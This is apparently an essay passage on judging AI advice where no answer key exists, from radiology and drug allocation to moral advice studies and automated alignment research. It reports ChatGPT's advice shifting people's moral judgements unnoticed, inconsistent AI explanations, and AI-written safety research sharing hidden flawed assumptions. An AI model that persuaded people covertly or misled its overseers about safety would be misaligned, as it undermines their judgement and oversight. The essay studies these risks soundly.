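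She learns something only when one case satisfies her and the other doesn't. Suppose each AI shows her the best of five drafts, with the same chances of satisfying her as in the earlier single-AI model. About two-thirds of the time both cases satisfy her, and because the evidence is balanced, her estimate stays at 30%. If only the case for "malignant" satisfies her, the likelihood ratio is 47 and her estimate rises to 95%. If only the case for "benign" satisfies her, her estimate falls to about 1%. One of these two results occurs roughly a third of the time. A satisfying case from the first AI alone would have raised her estimate only to 39%.

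These figures assume that the two systems fail independently and search equally hard. With 20 drafts each, both arguments would satisfy her 99% of the time. She would have two good arguments but no better idea which diagnosis was right. That could still be useful if it stopped her from accepting the first diagnosis too quickly.

An opposing case also can't reveal a fact that neither system has, and two systems trained on the same textbooks may share the same mistake. This matters most when the AI disagrees with the whole field. The experts' case is then the easiest to write, because it is already in the textbooks, and a second AI will produce a fluent version of it whether or not the experts are right. If the radiologist finds that case convincing, she has learned little that she hadn't already learned in training. She learns more if the second AI, defending the accepted view, can't answer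 a specific point that she has checked herself.

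## Questions that have no answer key

A biopsy would show whether the nodule on the radiologist's scan is malignant, but no test would show whether her hospital should give a scarce cancer drug to the patients who would gain the most years from it or to those closest to death. An AI can disagree with the hospital's ethics committee about the drug, and its reasons may sound just as persuasive as its reasons about the nodule.

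For many questions in ethics, policy, strategy and conceptual research, nobody has an independent way to establish the right answer. An expert and an AI may also agree on every fact and still disagree about which outcome is better.

### What the experts lose

The committee can't look up how often the AI was right in past disputes about fairness, because nobody could score them. Using the system for longer won't help much either. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants who never saw the correct answers trusted good and bad advisers about equally.

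A hospital that treats the sickest patients first sees only how people fare under that rule. Suppose it also tried another rule and found that one saved more years of life, while the other led to fewer deaths within a month. Its committee would still have to decide which result was better.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but on these questions people usually dispute the premises. A proof can still show that people want incompatible things. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no way of combining voters' rankings into one ranking meets a short list of conditions that each sound reasonable. Anyone who wanted all of them has to give one up, and the proof doesn't settle which.

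The likelihood ratio is also harder to use. If a question has a true answer that nobody can discover, the ratio exists but nobody can measure it. If the dispute is purely about values, there may be no true answer for the AI to get right. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have true answers.

Researchers sometimes use human opinion as an answer key, scoring a model by how well it predicts people's moral verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) objects that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. This method is least helpful when an AI disagrees with people, because it counts the disagreement as an error. Scoring an AI against radiologists' readings has the same problem.

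### What an explanation can still do

Suppose the hospital has enough of the drug for ten patients, and twenty need it. Ten are about 40 years old and would each gain ten years of life. The other ten are about 75, would each gain four years, and will die first without it. The committee normally treats the sickest first. An AI recommends treating the younger patients, for three reasons:

- This would save 100 years of life, compared with 40 for the older patients.
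- A hospital should save as many years of life as it can.
- Nothing else about these patients matters enough to change the answer.

The committee can check the 100 years against the drug's trials. The duty to save as many years as possible is a value, which a member may reject. If she does, she would know which premise she disagrees with and that another trial of the drug wouldn't settle the matter. The last reason is the easiest to overlook, because a real explanation would probably leave it out.

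The AI's figures also make the trade-off explicit. To prefer the older patients on the basis of years alone, members would have to value one year of an older patient's life at more than 2.5 years of a younger patient's. Otherwise they need another kind of reason, such as a duty not to abandon people who are about to die. Some members may be comfortable with that, and others may realize they had never thought it through. They can learn this even if they don't trust the AI, and even if the reasons it gave aren't what produced its recommendation.

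The members can then ask the AI about other cases. If a hospital should save as many years of life as it can, a patient whose disability shortens her life should get lower priority than an otherwise identical patient without one. If the AI agrees, the members learn what its principle implies, and may reject the principle for that reason. If it disagrees, years of life were not its whole reason, and they should ask what else affected the recommendation. It is best to put each case to the AI in a separate session, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. A comparison like this discredited GPT-5.2's explanation in the driving dilemma, when swapping the sexes reversed its choice.

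Consistent answers can still be wrong, since a system could apply a bad principle to every case. But if its verdicts contradict its principle, it must be wrong about one or the other, and the committee can discover this without an answer key.

### Advice that people rate highly

Most research on AI moral advice has instead measured how good the advice seems to people. Danica Dillion and colleagues compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas and judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, with no significant difference in nuance. Scientific American quotes Dillion and colleagues' conclusion that language models have "in some respects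 achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning", and reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned readers to take such studies with a grain of salt.

A rating of "correct" in this study means that the advice seemed correct to the rater. Raters tend to find advice correct when they already agree with it, so advice that contradicted their views would probably score badly even if it were right.

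The raters were also members of the public. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) included a panel of academics and clergy to see whether experts would judge differently. Participants read 20 dilemmas from the column, and some chose between Appiah's advice and GPT-4's without knowing which was which. Laypeople found GPT-4's more useful 59.6% of the time, MBA students 51.3% and the experts 55.5%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Just 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%.

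In a later, larger experiment, 642 laypeople preferred GPT-4's advice in 53.7% of cases when they didn't know its source and in 46.8% when they did. The advice was the same, so its perceived usefulness depends partly on things unrelated to its merits.

Writing style may be one reason people rate GPT-4's moral answers highly. GPT-4 had one of Appiah's replies to imitate, but Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the higher ratings to style.

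### Advice that changes people's judgements

Other experiments measured whether advice influenced people. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it several times whether it was right to sacrifice one life to save five (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 2023). It argued for or against the sacrifice, depending on how they phrased the question.

They then showed people one of these answers before asking about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In one version, the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. When ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice, 63% of people approved of pushing him, compared with 25% when it argued against.

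Most people didn't notice the influence. When asked, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. But the judgements they said they would have made differed according to which advice they had read.

This no longer describes ChatGPT, which later stopped taking sides on the trolley problem. The result about people is harder to dismiss. The advice influenced them even though the system's answers to the question were inconsistent, so the influence can't have come from the system's moral insight.

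The same researchers then tested whether ChatGPT's reasons made any difference. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), they gave 1,269 people the bridge dilemma with ChatGPT's advice, but deleted the sentences arguing for that advice for some of them. They also told some people that the advice came from "a moral advisor".

| Source people saw | Reasons included | Approved of pushing, when advised to | Approved of pushing, when advised not to |
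|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |

In every comparison, removing the reasons from ChatGPT's advice made no statistically significant difference to whether people followed it. Those who did follow it rated it as more plausible with reasons (4.31 out of 6) than without them (3.49). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow the advice either way because moral dilemmas are unpleasant to think about and any advice offers a way out.

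If that is right, these people weren't judging the argument at all. They had about five minutes and nothing at stake, and they read a short transcript about one famous puzzle. An ethics committee has to defend its decision to colleagues and patients, so it probably looks at the reasons more closely.

Longer conversations can have lasting effects. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two advisers from GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never using a person merely as a means, and the other from consequences. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of the two, and used the participants' verdicts to estimate separately how much weight participants gave to rules and to consequences.

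People moved towards their own adviser's principle. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in the weight they gave to rules and 1.0 in the weight they gave to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.5 and 0.7.

Each adviser raised the weight people gave to its own principle without measurably lowering the weight they gave to the other. So the two groups didn't quite come to hold opposite beliefs, and some people may have learned to appreciate a consideration they had neglected. But which consideration that was depended on random assignment, and they had no way to tell whether the change was an improvement.

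### Whether training in ethics helps

*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that changing the order in which people read pairs of moral cases shifted the verdicts of professional philosophers about as much as those of other people. One pair was pushing a man in front of a trolley and flipping a switch that diverts it towards him. Moral philosophers should be harder to sway, because they know the standard cases and the arguments about them.

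In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to create conditions in which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each case and were told to consider other versions of it and other ways of describing it.

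The experiment also tested wording. A programme that saves 200 of 800 people for certain is the same as one in which 600 die for certain, but people tend to prefer the safe option when they read about lives saved and to gamble when they read about deaths. The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as the other academics. The delay didn't reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a previously stable opinion about them, or self-reported expertise on the issues.

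Order effects are a problem for a committee that uses cases to find the premise it rejects. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed, including the doctrine that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. An AI has to present its cases in some order, and an ethicist who saw them in a different order might reject a different premise. The committee could check for this by giving its members the cases in different orders. If they still reject the same premise, the order probably isn't the cause.

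Philosophers may do a little better on some tests. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by diverting it towards a fisherman. Describing this as saving the five or as killing the fisherman significantly affected laypeople's judgments but not philosophers'. However, Horvath and Wiegmann concede that the effect on laypeople would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests, and across all five cases the framing effects didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

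A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article objected that intuitions about cases don't reveal moral truth, and are useful because they show people what they are already committed to. Horvath and Wiegmann reply that bias is still a problem on that view, because it can keep people from seeing their real commitments.

All these experiments tested reactions to cases, which are only part of what philosophers work on. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were substantially better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. An ethicist may therefore be good at noticing when an AI's conclusion doesn't follow, but no better than anyone else at telling whether its description of a case has swayed her.

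### AI-written conceptual research

The most consequential dispute of this kind is about AI alignment, research on making AI systems do what people intend. Many researchers hope AI systems will do much of this research themselves. Some of it is experimental, with measurable results, but some is conceptual, such as deciding what would count as evidence that a system is honest.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes two ways people could come to rely on alignment research done by AI. They can evaluate the research itself, or they can trust the process that produced it, perhaps because the same system does well on questions with known answers and they have good evidence that it isn't trying to mislead them. Carlsmith expects experimental work to be easier to evaluate and therefore easier to automate, and he hopes that automating it will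 then help with the conceptual problems. He thinks the effort has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways.

Trusting the process means relying on its track record on other questions. For example, a radiologist might trust an AI about a nodule that nobody can safely biopsy because the AI was right about nodules that surgeons did biopsy. This inference is only as strong as the similarity between the two sets of nodules.

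Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that either method is ready (*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, 2026). They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If people train an AI on their own approval of such work, its remaining mistakes will be the ones people don't notice.

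Some of those mistakes would be unlike human ones. In one of their examples, an AI gives a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model under test, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. A reviewer looking for the errors that colleagues make might never check the file names.

Testing the AI on easier questions doesn't solve the problem. A developer could train an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the training has the same flaw. Nor can anyone confirm that the skill carried over without being able to judge the new tests.

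Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine results. Suppose ten AI-written papers each support the conclusion that a new system is safe. Each paper would certainly support that conclusion if the system were safe, and would have a 50% chance of supporting it if the system were unsafe. If the papers are independent, all ten would support the conclusion for an unsafe system only once in 1,024 times. Someone who initially thought the system had a 50% chance of being unsafe should then lower that estimate to about 0.1%.

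If there is a 10% chance that all ten papers share a mistaken assumption that makes them reach a favourable conclusion whether or not the system is safe, the chance that it is unsafe rises roughly ninetyfold, to about 9%. Ninety more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly change that. A reader could check each paper, find nothing wrong with its reasoning, and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

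Other sciences have survived bad judgement because later work corrected it. Nineteenth-century physicists thought a medium called the aether carried light, and physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues give this example but don't think alignment can rely on such corrections, because people might deploy a dangerous system before they discover the mistake. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that people can ultimately use revenue and other objective measures to tell whether AI has become more capable, but must rely on fallible human judgement to tell whether it is aligned.

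*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which AI researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8 work on one known failure at a time, such as deception or flattery. Fixes are judged by benchmarks that people choose in advance, so the reviewers' impression of the research matters much less. This is a good way to avoid the problem when the failure is well understood, but somebody still has to make the fuzzy judgment of whether the benchmark measures deception.

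Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would test the method itself, even though the answers to the questions it is meant for can't be checked. Researchers could give non-experts a problem that specialists can judge reliably, and see which kinds of AI help bring the non-experts closer to the specialists' verdict. They could also use finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to know the results.

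Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, is more pessimistic. He argues that AI learns best where there is plenty of data or quick, easy feedback, and philosophy has neither. He thinks AI might slow philosophy down by producing plausible arguments and persuading people that their own bad ideas are good. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he says that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it can work, which could take decades. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, a conversation with him, discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI on crucial questions about the long-run future.

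That may be too much to ask, since mathematicians proved theorems reliably long before they agreed on what a proof was. Dai could answer that a false theorem eventually leads to a contradiction or a wrong calculation, while a false philosophical argument may never lead to a failure its supporters would recognize. Krügel and colleagues' results lend some support to his worry about persuasion, but they don't show how a community of critics would cope over several years.

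### How experts manage without an answer key

Philosophers, lawyers and policy analysts routinely judge each other's arguments without an answer key. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* lists prizes for essays on questions that no experiment could settle. The judges included the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley.

Some arguments of this kind earn lasting agreement. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two counterexamples to a common definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and knows that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so he concludes that the man who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job himself, and happens to have ten coins too. His belief is justified and true, but most philosophers agree that it isn't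 knowledge.

Philosophers didn't need to trust Gettier or know his record, because his argument was short and they could judge the case for themselves. Critics have also had sixty years to look for flaws in it. An AI could produce an argument like that, and experts should take it as seriously as they took Gettier's.

They would find it harder to do this for hundreds of long arguments at once. Criticism is slow, and it works partly because critics differ from the author and from one another. If AI systems also wrote most of the criticism, they might share the author's blind spots, much as the ten papers shared one assumption. The hospital's committee has even less time. It must allocate the drug this month, and by then only a few people will have read the AI's argument for treating the younger patients.
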